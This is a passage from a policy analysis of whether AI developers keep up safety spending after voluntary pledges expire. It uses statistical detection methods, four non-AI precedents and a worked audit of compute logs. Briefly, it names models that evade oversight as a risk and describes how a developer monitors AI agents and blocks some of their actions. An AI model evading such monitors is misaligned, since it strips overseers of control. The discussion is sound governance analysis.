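Competition gives developers a reason to cut safety spending. Mathur reports that the six-week delay was substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called its delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and the company now also answers to public shareholders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, though he hopes companies will compete on safety instead.

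While a pledge is in force, managers can tell impatient investors that the company promised to spend the money. After it lapses, they have to defend the same budget on its merits, perhaps while a rival is cutting its own. This pressure could cause a sudden drop in spending, especially if several companies' pledges expire together and one of them cuts first.

A company may also cut safety spending because it expects to make another promise. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed what happens when planners base future targets partly on current performance. A firm that does well today earns a reward but faces a harder target tomorrow, so it has a reason to hold back. In the standard example, described in Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, a Soviet factory that met or exceeded its plan received a higher target in later years, which weakened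 its manager's incentive to make an effort.

Suppose a government asks the ledger company in year 6 for a new pledge to spend 3% of R&D more on safety than it has recently. If the company had kept safety spending at 12% of R&D, it would have to reach 15%. Because its spending slipped to 10.5%, it has to reach only 13.5%. On an R&D budget of $8 billion, the lower target saves it $120 million a year.

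Setting the new target from recent spending therefore penalizes companies whose spending lasted. The American rule that requires school districts to spend at least 90% of what they spent the previous year has the same flaw, because a district that spends more this year raises its own minimum for next year. One remedy is for the government to use two baselines. It could set the new target from the company's year-0 share, so that spending the company has sustained counts towards the new promise, and use recent spending only to estimate what the new promise adds.

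It is hard to say how strong the ratchet effect would be. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment on firms and workers, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. A developer negotiating with a single government would have no obvious equivalent to that competition. But the effect is probably weak now, because developers write their own pledges and nobody sets their targets from past spending. It would matter more if regulators began to set safety budgets.

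### How long it takes to notice a fall

Suppose safety work averages 6% of a company's weekly R&D compute, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds of weeks fall between 4% and 8%. After the pledge lapses, the average drops to 5%. A checker needs enough weekly figures from before and after the lapse to distinguish this drop from ordinary variation.

The usual formula for the number of weeks on each side is

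*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the fall in the average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of cases in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real fall of this size four times in five.

| Fall in the average weekly share | Independent weeks needed on each side |
|---|---|
| From 6% to 5.5% | 252 |
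| From 6% to 5% | 63 |
| From 6% to 4% | 16 |
| From 6% to 3% | 7 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many weeks of data. A checker could notice within two months that a company had halved its safety share, though a more exact test adds a week or two when there are so few weeks of data. Detecting a fall of one percentage point would take more than a year of figures on each side of the end date.

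Gradual declines are harder to detect than sudden ones. If the share falls steadily from 6% to 5% over the 63 weeks after the lapse, it averages 5.5%, and the table shows that detecting a drop to 5.5% takes far more than 63 weeks.

The formula also assumes that each week is independent of the one before, which is unlikely when training runs last months. If half of one week's departure from the average typically carries over into the next, a checker needs about three times as many weeks. Detecting the one-point fall would then take about 190 weeks on each side of the end date, but the ledger company's entire pledge lasted only 156.

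A single week is very weak evidence about a trend. Anthropic reported a safety share of 6% for one week of July 2026. Outsiders don't know how much that share varies from week to week, but if its standard deviation were 2 percentage points, the 6% would be compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 2% to 10%. A comparison with one week from the following year would show a statistically significant drop only if the share had fallen to about 0.5% or less, and it would miss a halving of the long-run average more than four times in five.

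One week's figure is still useful because it shows that the company can produce the number, gives a rough idea of its size, and records a definition that later reports can follow. Anthropic presented its figures as a snapshot and expected them to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace, so a higher share next year might reflect an industry-wide slowdown rather than a decision to keep funding safety.

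A complete log avoids the sampling problem. The company would know exactly what share went to safety work in the year before the lapse and in the year after. The only remaining doubt would be whether a one-point change is unusual for that company. The fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would come close to a complete log, and would also include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

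As with crash fixing, a constant classification error cancels out of the comparison, but one that starts or stops around the lapse does not.

### When spending should fall

The strongest objection to these measures is that spending is an input, and what matters is whether the models are safe. A company that solves a problem should stop paying to solve it. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It would be odd to insist that a company keep as many people on that work after clearing such a backlog. Automation could also let a smaller team do the same research. In either case, a persistence ratio of 25% might reflect success.

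The objection is right about solved problems, and a checker has to allow for them. The argument from automation is weaker than it looks, because the ratio measures safety's share of R&D spending. Suppose AI agents make all research 30% cheaper by year 5. The ledger company's $525 million of safety spending would then buy as much research as $750 million did before, but its other $4,475 million of R&D spending would also buy as much as about $6,390 million did. Safety would still be 10.5% of the work. To explain a falling share by automation, the company has to show that safety research became cheaper *relative to* the rest of its research.

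The opposite may be true, because safety research that depends on human expertise may be slower to automate. Safety's share of spending would then have to rise just to keep the two kinds of research in the same proportion.

More productive safety research doesn't necessarily justify spending less on it. Gan's front-loaded plan cuts safety compute relative to customers' compute by at least 10% a month in the baseline case, while neither is at a limit. The plan assumes that safety research does not become much more productive. If productivity rises fast enough, the developer should instead shift compute towards safety over time. In Gan's scenario, that would require productivity to rise more than threefold over a development period of about 18 months.

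The declining plan also assumes that the danger ends when the period of rapid development does, that customers' losses count equally at every date, and that what safety researchers learn depends on their share of compute rather than the amount. Gan notes that growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner can give the opposite result, with a richer society putting more of its resources into safety. A company therefore can't justify a cut just by citing economic theory.

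A developer whose safety spending falls after a commitment ends can offer evidence about the work itself. If a red team's budget falls from $40 million to $20 million, a checker can ask whether the team still runs the same tests on every new model. A harder test would be to plant known flaws in a model and see whether the team finds as many as it did with the larger budget. Counting published papers or completed evaluations would be a poor substitute, because a team can easily produce more of both without making anything safer.

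Evaluators should compare safety output with the pace of AI development, because a steady amount per year may not be enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report, so others can't easily check the estimate. If the estimate is right, a safety team whose yearly output hasn't changed is producing about half as much for each advance in capability.

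The range of risks that a company's safety teams work on is probably more informative than how much the teams produce. Before the commitment starts, the company can list these risks, such as theft of model weights, help with biological weapons and models that evade oversight. After a cut in safety spending, every risk on the list should still have people, compute and regular tests, unless the company can explain why the risk no longer applies. A company that retreats from safety work will often stop working on some risks entirely, even if its remaining teams are as productive as before.

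Monitoring can be checked in a similar way. Infobae reports that Anthropic measures its monitoring of AI agents by coverage, delay and how often the monitors escalate a case. If spending on monitoring halves while coverage and delay stay the same, the company has probably become more efficient. The rate of blocked actions is less useful because it could fall if the agents behave better or if the monitors miss more. Anthropic's live monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions.

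A company's explanation for a cut is also more credible if the company gave it in advance. For example, it could state at the start that it will halve its human red-teaming budget once an automated tester has found at least 95% of the flaws that people find, on three models in a row. A cut made after meeting that condition is good evidence of efficiency. If the company first mentions automation a month after the pledge lapses, its explanation deserves much less weight, because by then it could describe almost any cut as an efficiency gain.

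A company that passes these tests should still publish the unadjusted 25% alongside its explanation. To adjust the ratio for efficiency, it would have to estimate how much cheaper its own research had become, and outsiders could not check that estimate.

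## What happened after other voluntary commitments ended

The ledger company's persistence ratio is easy to calculate because its accounts are invented and complete. Real companies seldom leave such a record after a promise lapses, and most AI safety pledges are too recent to have left one. Four older commitments outside AI, on drug research, jobs, greenhouse gases and toxic chemicals, give some idea of what a checker might find.

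### Canadian drug research

Until 1987, Canada let generic manufacturers copy patented medicines in return for a royalty. A new law that year delayed such copying for seven to ten years after a medicine reached the market. In response, the trade association for brand-name drug makers, now called Innovative Medicines Canada, publicly promised that its members would raise their Canadian R&D from 4.9% of sales to 8% by the end of 1991 and 10% by the end of 1996 (Duncan and Blaker, 1991, *R&D Expenditures in Canada and Other Countries*, a draft paper for the federal government).

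The promise was better specified than the AI pledges because it included a starting level, though it was not legally enforceable. The association had measured the 4.9% itself by surveying its members. Duncan and Blaker thought the official definition of R&D would have produced a slightly lower figure.

It is less clear when the promise ended. On a plain reading, the companies had fulfilled it once they reached 10% in 1996. But *Multinational Pharmaceutical Companies Shortchange Canada in Research and Development Investments*, by Lee, Mahl and colleagues, describes a 1993 letter in which the association's president said the commitment would stand for as long as the 1987 law did. The law is still in force, so they regard the promise as broken. Bill Dempster, a reader who commented on their article, quoted another passage of the letter, which assumed that the business and regulatory environment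 would "not undergo substantial change," and argued that this environment had changed radically. The same spending figures are therefore consistent with the industry having kept its promise, having broken it, or no longer being bound by it because conditions had changed.

Those numbers exist because the Government of Canada's *Patent Act* (1985) requires the Patented Medicine Prices Review Board (PMPRB), a federal body, to report every year how much companies with patented medicines spend on Canadian R&D relative to their Canadian sales. Companies must file the figures, and the Board can order them to comply. The reporting requirement continued after 1996, and the Board still uses the tax definition of R&D that applied in December 1987.

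The table gives selected years from PMPRB's *Annual Report 2024*. The last column shows a persistence ratio, which is each year's gain over the 4.9% starting level divided by the gain in 1996. The gains are measured in shares of sales instead of shares of R&D.

| Year | R&D as a share of sales | Points above 4.9% | Share of the 1996 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6.1% | 1.2 | |
| 1991 | 9.7% | 4.8 | |
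| 1993 | 10.6% | 5.7 | |
| 1995 | 11.7% | 6.8 | |
| 1996 | 11.4% | 6.5 | 100% |
| 1998 | 11.5% | 6.6 | 102% |
| 2001 | 9.9% | 5.0 | 77% |
| 2006 | 8.1% | 3.2 | 49% |
| 2011 | 5.6% | 0.7 | 11% |
| 2013 | 4.4% | −0.5 | −8% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | −1.0 | −15% |
| 2022 | 3.1% | −1.8 | −28% |
| 2024 | 4.1% | −0.8 | −12% |

The companies passed 10% in 1993, three years before the 1996 target date. Someone checking in 1998 would have concluded that the whole gain had lasted. But the ratio first dropped below 10% in 2001, and it did not fall below its starting level until 2013.

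The companies' reported R&D spending rose from C$166 million in 1988 to C$1,295 million in 2024, a nearly eightfold increase before adjusting for inflation, but their sales grew almost twelvefold.

#### Did the promise cause the rise?

Duncan and Blaker used the old 4.9% share of sales as their baseline and calculated that the industry spent an additional C$265.9 million from 1988 to 1990. Their 1988 baseline seems to be C$10 million too low, because they give C$123 million and 4.9% of that year's sales is C$133 million. The corrected total should be about C$256 million.

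They also reported that drug companies were spending more on research worldwide, and that some commentators suspected Canada was only getting the share of this growing total that it would have received anyway. If so, the baseline should have risen during the 1990s, and the promise added less than the table implies.

The later fall is harder to attribute to a worldwide trend. In the 11 countries with which the Board compares Canada, R&D averaged 19.5% of sales in 2001, 20.0% in 2012 and 19.7% in 2022, while Canada's ratio fell from 9.9% to 3.1%. The foreign figures come from industry associations that may define R&D differently, so the levels can't be compared, but this affects the changes less. The average also hides large falls in Sweden, Britain and France, so Canada was not alone in losing research relative to sales.

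#### The argument over the definition

The industry disputes the official series. Innovative Medicines Canada's *Canada's R&D Pharmaceutical Sector* calls the 1987 tax definition outdated because it leaves out investments in biotechnology start-ups and partnerships with hospitals and universities. The association puts the industry's ratio between 7.7% and 10%, using data from the national statistics agency.

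This claim has some merit. The Board does count some payments to universities and hospitals, which came to C$155 million in 2024, but it generally excludes unrestricted grants and equity investments in young companies if the money could be used for other things. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Research and Development Pharmaceutical Sector, 2023* (2026), which the association commissioned but the agency carried out independently, puts the sector's R&D at C$2.7 billion to C$3.5 billion in 2023, compared with the Board's total of C$1.07 billion. Statistics Canada defines R&D using an international standard, the Frascati Manual. It gives a range because two companies may both report the same research when one pays for it and the other performs it.

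But the agency's sector includes businesses outside the association, which made the promise only for its members. Lee and colleagues separate members from non-members for 2019. By the Board's definition, members spent C$652.6 million, or 3.9% of their revenue, which implies revenue of about C$16.7 billion. Dividing the other estimates by that revenue gives a rough comparison.

| Definition of R&D, association members in 2019 | Spending (C$ million) | Approximate share of revenue |
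|---|---|---|
| 1987 tax rules, used by the Board | 653 | 3.9% |
| Tax rules as updated in 2014 | 738 | 4.4% |
| Frascati Manual, lower estimate | 900 | 5.4% |
| Frascati Manual, upper estimate | 1,400 | 8.4% |

Changing the definition can double the estimate, but all of these estimates are below 10%. Modernising the tax definition alone adds only half a percentage point.

The industry's objection is more serious when applied to the trend. Using the same definition every year helps a checker compare figures, unless the work itself has moved outside that definition. If companies closed laboratories in Canada and began funding start-ups instead, the official series would record a cut even though some of the spending had only moved. The agency's studies begin with 2018, so they can't show how much of the earlier fall this explains. Its older figures can't fill the gap either, because they cover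 a different group of firms and only the research those firms did in-house. For 1988, these differences led the agency to calculate a ratio of 4.4% when the Board found 6.1%.

Dempster raised a problem with the revenue half of the ratio. Drug makers now pay Canadian insurers large rebates, which he thought reduced prices by around 35% overall. If companies don't subtract these rebates from the revenues they report to the Board, the 2024 ratio based on what they actually received would be about 6.3%, not 4.1%. Even with this sizeable correction, the ratio would still be far below its level in the 1990s.

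The Canadian case is the closest of the four to an AI safety-spending commitment, because it concerns a share of money for research and has nearly three decades of data after the target date. Two differences limit the comparison. Drug makers could lower their Canadian share by moving research abroad without doing less of it, whereas a developer's safety share counts the work wherever it takes place. Also, an association made the promise, so no single company owed 10%. In 2024, 46 of the 101 companies for which the Board could calculate a ratio reported no R&D in Canada.

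### SoftBank's undertakings on Arm

When the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy Arm, a chip designer based in Cambridge, it promised to double Arm's UK headcount within five years and increase its headcount elsewhere, according to Arm's announcement on 18 July 2016 (ARM, 2016). SoftBank also promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge.

Foreign buyers of British companies had made such promises before, and Fortune (2016) describes a history of buyers making grand promises during a takeover and then promptly breaking them. The UK's Takeover Code, the rulebook for buying public companies, had since divided these statements into two kinds. Osborne Clarke's *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court* describes the weaker kind, a statement of intention, which must be accurate and reasonable when the buyer makes it. The buyer can still change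 course, but if it does so within twelve months, it must consult the Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, and may have to announce the change.

Giving a *post-offer undertaking* is voluntary, but anyone who gives one must comply with it (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016). The company sends the Panel written reports confirming compliance. The Panel can require the company to appoint an independent supervisor and, as a last resort, ask a court to order compliance (Conventus Law, 2016). SoftBank's undertakings appear to have been the first under these rules.

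SoftBank's commitments on UK jobs at Arm were worded to address several ways of keeping only the letter of a promise. According to City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs*, the companies published Arm's headcount for 5 September 2016, which was 4,401 worldwide. City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won "national interest" backing from Theresa May* gives the target as at least 3,498 UK staff, which implies a starting level of 1,749.

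SoftBank could not reach that number just by transferring people to Cambridge from Arm's other offices, because it also had to increase the headcount abroad. It had to keep technical employees at 76.7% of the total, or about 2,680 of 3,498 staff, so it could not fill the quota with cheaper, unrelated jobs. SoftBank also agreed to make Arm give its own undertakings on headcount and headquarters, so that both companies were bound.

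The undertakings required SoftBank to reach these levels within five years, by autumn 2021. A company that hired steadily and one that hired most of the staff in the final months would both have complied, although the first would have provided far more years of work. The undertakings did not require SoftBank to maintain these levels after the deadline.

The reporting also ended when the undertakings expired, because its purpose was to confirm compliance to the Panel. After that, anyone who wanted to know how many people Arm employed in Britain relied on what Arm and SoftBank chose to publish or were legally required to publish for other reasons.

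SoftBank seems to have reached the target on time, according to press coverage, but the final compliance report would be much better evidence. In March 2022, about six months after the deadline, Arm told its staff that it planned to cut up to 15% of its workforce worldwide, with most of the losses expected in Britain and the United States.

The timing suggests that SoftBank kept the jobs only for as long as it had to, but Arm's managers also had a reason to reduce costs that had nothing to do with the undertakings. SoftBank had agreed in 2020 to sell Arm to Nvidia, and when that sale collapsed in February 2022, Arm had to prepare for a stock market listing. The cuts in the United States support this second explanation, since SoftBank had promised only some increase in staff outside Britain and had no doubling of staff there to reverse.

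The two explanations are compatible. The collapse of the sale may have given SoftBank a reason to cut costs, and the end of the undertakings may have left it free to cut UK staff. If the sale had collapsed a year earlier, SoftBank would have had the same reason to cut costs, but letting UK staff fall below 3,498 at the deadline would have breached its undertakings. Separating the two effects would require Arm's hiring plans from 2021, or at least its monthly UK headcount before and after the deadline.

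If Arm's UK staff had fallen by the full 15%, from exactly 3,498 to about 2,970, Arm would still have kept 70% of the jobs it had added since 2016. The undertakings did not create all of those jobs, because a growing chip designer would have added some of them under any owner.

For AI developers, the Arm case is mainly useful as a model of a binding promise with a supervisor. It is a poor guide to what would happen to safety spending, partly because headcount is easier to define than safety work. SoftBank also gave its undertakings while seeking approval for a £24 billion purchase, which gave the British government and Arm's shareholders leverage that nobody has over a developer announcing a pledge on its own website.

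### Corporate emissions targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The targets came from CDP, which collects companies' environmental disclosures. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or its emissions from purchased energy. Together the companies accounted for around 5% of the world's annual emissions.

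All of the targets ended in the same year, which makes the companies unusually easy to compare. The data from after that year were much weaker than the Canadian data, because companies report to CDP voluntarily and could stop mentioning a target they no longer wished to discuss.

| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release on the outcome | Companies with press coverage of the outcome |
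|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company had set it in an earlier year and did not disclose the outcome by 2021. Finnair's target for 2020 is an example. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, the airline's financial statements did not mention the target. Finnair had set two others, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

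Replacing a target is not always an evasion. Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 companies quietly dropped targets they were likely to miss, while others moved to more ambitious ones. On average, the 320 companies' emissions fell about as much as those of the companies that met their targets. But the researchers could calculate the outcome where a dropped or replaced target was an absolute amount and the company had disclosed its emissions, and 63.2% of those companies would have missed their targets. If the same were true of all 320, the number of failures would be about 290 instead of 88, or 28% of the sample. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of the missing targets vanished in 2020.

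Few companies that missed their targets were open about it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies. Of these reports, 26 acknowledged the failure, including 16 that did so explicitly, with words such as "missed" or "failed". The press covered three of the failures, all at companies that had explicitly admitted them.

Investors did not seem to react to missed targets, as share prices and trading volumes showed no significant response in the three days around any of the events at which the news might have come out. The researchers also found no significant worsening in the tone of environmental news or in most environmental ratings, and no significant increase in shareholder proposals. Announcing a target had improved a company's ratings and press coverage, so a company could benefit from setting a target and then miss it without apparent penalty.

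The silence may be part of the reason. Headlines about two of the three companies whose failures reached the press, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, mentioned the missed target. Their shares did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected over the following days, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Two companies are far too few to establish a cause, and many other things can move a share price in two weeks. But if investors were reacting to the missed targets, they punished companies that had admitted missing them.

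One result complicates the case for compulsory reporting. In countries that required some environmental disclosure, 34% of the targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, or that companies elsewhere may report successes of lower quality. A third possibility is that the rules required companies to publish their emissions but not to say whether they had met their targets or dropped them. Readers would then have to find the old targets and compare them with the published emissions themselves.

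The study shows whether companies reached their emissions targets, but not whether emissions stayed down in 2022 or 2023. The year 2020 was an unusual time to test the targets because the pandemic reduced travel and production. A company might also meet a target by selling a factory, whose emissions would continue under another owner. Like emissions targets, AI safety pledges can end without anyone noticing. For example, a developer could replace an expiring pledge with a more ambitious one for 2030 and never report on the first.

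### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to join its 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The agency wrote to about 8,100 companies over several years, and roughly 1,300 joined. Those that joined had produced more than 60% of the 1988 total.

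Vidovic and Khanna (2011) explain in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* that the companies had no individual targets and faced no penalty for staying out or leaving. Members received publicity, certificates and a chance to share information about cleaner methods. The EPA ended the programme in 1995, as McGuire and Hoang note.

The emissions data did not depend on 33/50, because American law requires industrial plants to report toxic emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they have joined a voluntary scheme. Plants therefore had to keep reporting after 1995, even if their owners had lost interest in 33/50. The plants supply their own figures, which are not independently measured.

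According to the EPA, the programme succeeded, with the country reaching the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the baseline made the goal easier to reach. It was set at 1988, so cuts made in the three years before the programme began counted towards the goal. It also included two chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, whose production the United States was already phasing out by law because they damage the ozone layer.

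Vidovic and Khanna tested whether the programme itself had reduced emissions. In a sample of 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined, they compared plants that had made their own commitments to the EPA with plants that had not. Plants with larger emissions were more likely to commit. After adjusting for this and for differences in regulation and local pressure, they found that committing was not associated with lower emissions, so the fall in releases apparently had other causes.

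The researchers compared plants within participating companies because only the company received the publicity, so a plant got no special reward for committing. This isolates the effect of a promise without incentives, which is what they wanted to study, but it can miss an effect of the programme as a whole. Suppose a company joined and told all its plants to cut emissions by 30%, but only half of them wrote to the EPA. The two groups would have identical records, and the comparison would show no effect even if the programme had caused every cut.

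Researchers disagree about the result. Vidovic and Khanna compare three plant-level estimates. Their own estimate and the one in Gamper-Rabindran's *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (2006) suggest that taking part led to little or no additional reduction in emissions. Gamper-Rabindran had data only on which companies joined, however, so she assumed that all of a member's plants took part. The third estimate, from a 2009 study by Bi and Khanna that included plants whose parent companies had never joined, suggests a significant additional reduction. Studies that compare whole companies have produced mixed results.

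Gamper-Rabindran also examined substitution, this programme's version of displacement. A plant can cut its air releases by putting the waste into water or land, or by sending it to another site. The 33/50 goals covered both releases and transfers, so a plant could not meet them merely by shipping the same chemicals to a treatment works if the shipment counted as a transfer. It could still switch to a chemical outside the list of 17. The register records each chemical and each destination separately, so a researcher can look for many of these shifts, which a single national total would not show.

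Vidovic and Khanna's emissions data stop in 1995, the year the programme ended, so their study cannot show whether participants let emissions rise again. The register would allow that comparison. But if, as their findings suggest, the programme did not cause companies to cut emissions, a later increase would need an explanation other than the programme's end. On Bi and Khanna's more favourable estimate, the same increase could be a reversal of cuts the programme had caused.

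Like an AI safety commitment, the programme was voluntary, but it measured pollution itself, whereas spending is only an input to safety. It also covered far more plants than there are AI developers to compare.

### Who was still counting

An outsider can study what happens after a commitment lapses only if someone other than the company keeps collecting comparable data. The four cases differ greatly in this respect.

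| Commitment | Who collected the data | Could a company stop reporting? | What the data can show after the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian drug research | A federal board, under the Patent Act | No, while it sold patented medicines | Share of sales spent on R&D, every year to 2024 |
| Arm's UK jobs | The Takeover Panel | Yes, once the undertakings expired | Only what the companies published |
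| 2020 emissions targets | CDP | Yes | Outcomes that companies disclosed |
| 33/50 programme | The EPA, through a separate register | No, while its plants met the legal conditions | Emissions by plant and chemical |

The enforceable promise was not the best documented. Of the four, only SoftBank's undertakings could be enforced in court, yet their supervision ended just as a reversal became possible. The aftermath of the Canadian promise is the best documented, although nobody could enforce that promise.

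Comparable data do not settle every dispute. Canadians have the numbers and still argue about what counts as research, and economists using the same register reached different conclusions about 33/50. But these disputes are about a shared record, and no such record exists for the missing emissions targets of companies that stopped disclosing.

These four cases cannot show how often companies reverse course after a commitment ends, because they were chosen for having enough evidence to discuss. Commitments that left too little evidence may have gone better or much worse. Companies may be slower to cut back when they know a public body is monitoring them, which would make the documented cases look better than the rest. Researchers may also be drawn to broken promises, which would make the documented cases look worse.

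There would be too few cases even without this selection. Only the Canadian case has a long measured record of decline after its target date. If someone had picked four lapsed commitments at random, measured all of them and found one reversal, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from under 1% to about 81%. Neither the Canadian case nor an AI developer's own first two good years can show whether the developer's safety spending will last after its pledge expires.

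## Checking the company's own records

Canada's drug makers could argue about their research spending for decades because a public body had collected the figures. AI developers hold most of their figures themselves, so an inspector who wants more than a published percentage needs permission to read the records behind it. With that access, the inspector could check whether 10% of the ledger company's R&D spending went to covered work in year 3, and check again in year 5.

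### The records an inspector would need

The most detailed record of compute is the log of the cluster's *scheduler*, the program that queues jobs and assigns them to chips. It can show who submitted each job, how many chips the job used, when it ran and which project it belonged to. The scheduler records all of this automatically except the project, which a person or script has to tag. A researcher can easily leave last month's red-teaming tag on a job that trains a product, so that the job is recorded as safety work.

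Cloud companies' invoices are a useful check on the logs because the developer doesn't write them. If a developer has paid for more chip time than its logs contain, either some jobs ran outside the scheduler or some logs are missing. For chips that the developer owns, the inspector would have to use purchase records and electricity bills, which are less precise. None of these documents shows what the chips were used for.

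To check staffing, the inspector would compare payroll with team assignments on several dates. A company that counted its safety staff only at the end of the year could move 30 people into a safety team in December and back out in February. Short interviews with a random sample of the team would help show whether its members worked on safety between the dates checked.

Budget decisions matter too, including refusals like those OpenAI's Superalignment team received. Suppose the ledger company's safety teams asked for 40 million extra chip-hours in year 3 and got 30 million, then asked for 60 million in year 5 and got 15 million. The share granted would have fallen from 75% to 25%, which might be the earliest sign that managers' priorities had changed. A fall in requests isn't necessarily reassuring, because people who expect a refusal may stop asking.

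The inspector should also search for projects whose tags changed without an entry in the log of category changes.

The company has to keep all of these records long enough for them to be useful. If it deletes its detailed logs after two years, nobody can check in year 5 how it classified work in year 0.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose the ledger company spent $2 billion of its $3 billion R&D budget in year 3 on compute. It rents chips for $2 per standard chip-hour, so its R&D used 1 billion chip-hours. It labelled 100 million of them, or 10%, as covered safety work. Under the pledge, a job counts if its main purpose was covered safety work.

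The auditor begins by matching the logs to the invoices.

| | Chip-hours (million) |
|---|---|
| On the cloud companies' invoices | 1,600 |
| Logged as R&D | 1,000 |
| Logged as serving customers | 520 |
| Logged as idle or under repair | 48 |
| Missing from the logs | 32 |

If all 32 million missing hours were R&D unrelated to safety, the covered share would fall from 10% to 9.7%. The auditor can report a gap of that size and continue the audit. A gap of 200 million hours could lower the share to 8.3%, so the auditor would have to explain it before continuing.

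This matching requires the company to measure compute the same way everywhere. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued that the lack of measurement standards made claims about compute harder to verify. They recommended that one or more AI labs account for the compute used in a single project in great detail and report what they learned about using the method more widely. The ledger company could likewise start with one safety project and find out how many of that project's chip-hours are mistagged before anyone audits the whole cluster.

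Next, the auditor draws a random sample of jobs, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours. Otherwise thousands of tiny tests would crowd out the few large runs that use most of the compute. The auditor makes 400 draws from the jobs labelled as covered and 1,000 from the rest of R&D.

Two AI researchers then classify each job from its description, code and outputs. They aren't shown the company's label or the team's name, because people who know the label tend to agree with it.

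| Company's label | Share of R&D chip-hours | Draws | Judged to be covered work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 10% | 400 | 340 (85%) |
| Everything else | 90% | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |

The estimated share of covered work is therefore

0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 1% = 8.5% + 0.9% = 9.4%

A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error, which measures that variation, is

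√(0.10² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 400 + 0.90² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.33 percentage points

The 95% range, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is about 8.7% to 10.1%. This range accounts only for sampling error, so the auditor should report the missing 32 million hours next to it.

The company may have reached 10% after all, but it wrongly counted about 15 million chip-hours, worth $30 million. If only work that the company labelled as covered at the time counts toward the pledge, the estimate is 8.5%, with a range of 8.2% to 8.8%, and the company missed its target. The pledge should specify in advance whether work not labelled at the time can count.

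Because the bottom row represents nine tenths of R&D, an error of one point in its 1% figure moves the total by 0.9 points, whereas the same error in the top row moves it by 0.1. During the commitment, the company has good reason to search its other projects for safety work it can claim. After the lapse, it has little reason to label safety work, so more of that work will probably be recorded under other headings. An auditor who sampled only the covered jobs in year 5 could miss this work and wrongly conclude that the company had cut safety spending.

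To compare years 3 and 5, the auditor should shuffle jobs from both years together, remove the dates as far as possible and give the jobs to the same reviewers. Reviewers who are too strict will then be too strict about both years.

With samples this large, the change between two years has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. That's precise enough to confirm that covered work fell from 10% of R&D to 6%, but not to confirm the persistence ratio, because the additional spending that remained in year 5 was only 0.5% of R&D. Reducing the margin for a single year from 0.66 to 0.25 points would take about seven times as many draws, or nearly 10,000.

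AI systems could do much of that sorting, but people would have to check a random sample of it. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Sorting job descriptions is presumably easier than reconstructing an attack, but that should be tested.

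### Adapting GovAI's metrics

Some of the figures an auditor needs resemble metrics already proposed for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) sets out 14 of these metrics. Most of the team works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They rated each metric for feasibility and for sensitivity, meaning how much harm disclosure might do to the company or its staff. Three of the metrics bear directly on safety spending.

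| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | What a check on safety spending would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Separate counts for covered and uncovered safety teams |
| Distribution of compute use | Moderate to high | High | A second tag for each job's purpose |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | High | Moderate | Separate figures for safety and for other R&D |

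Headcount needs the least adaptation, since Chan and colleagues already want companies to break it down by team and leave out product and business staff. Personnel departments hold the numbers. The metric also covers researchers' performance, perhaps estimated from salaries or compute budgets. A spending check can leave out this part, which companies would find hardest to standardise and most awkward to share.

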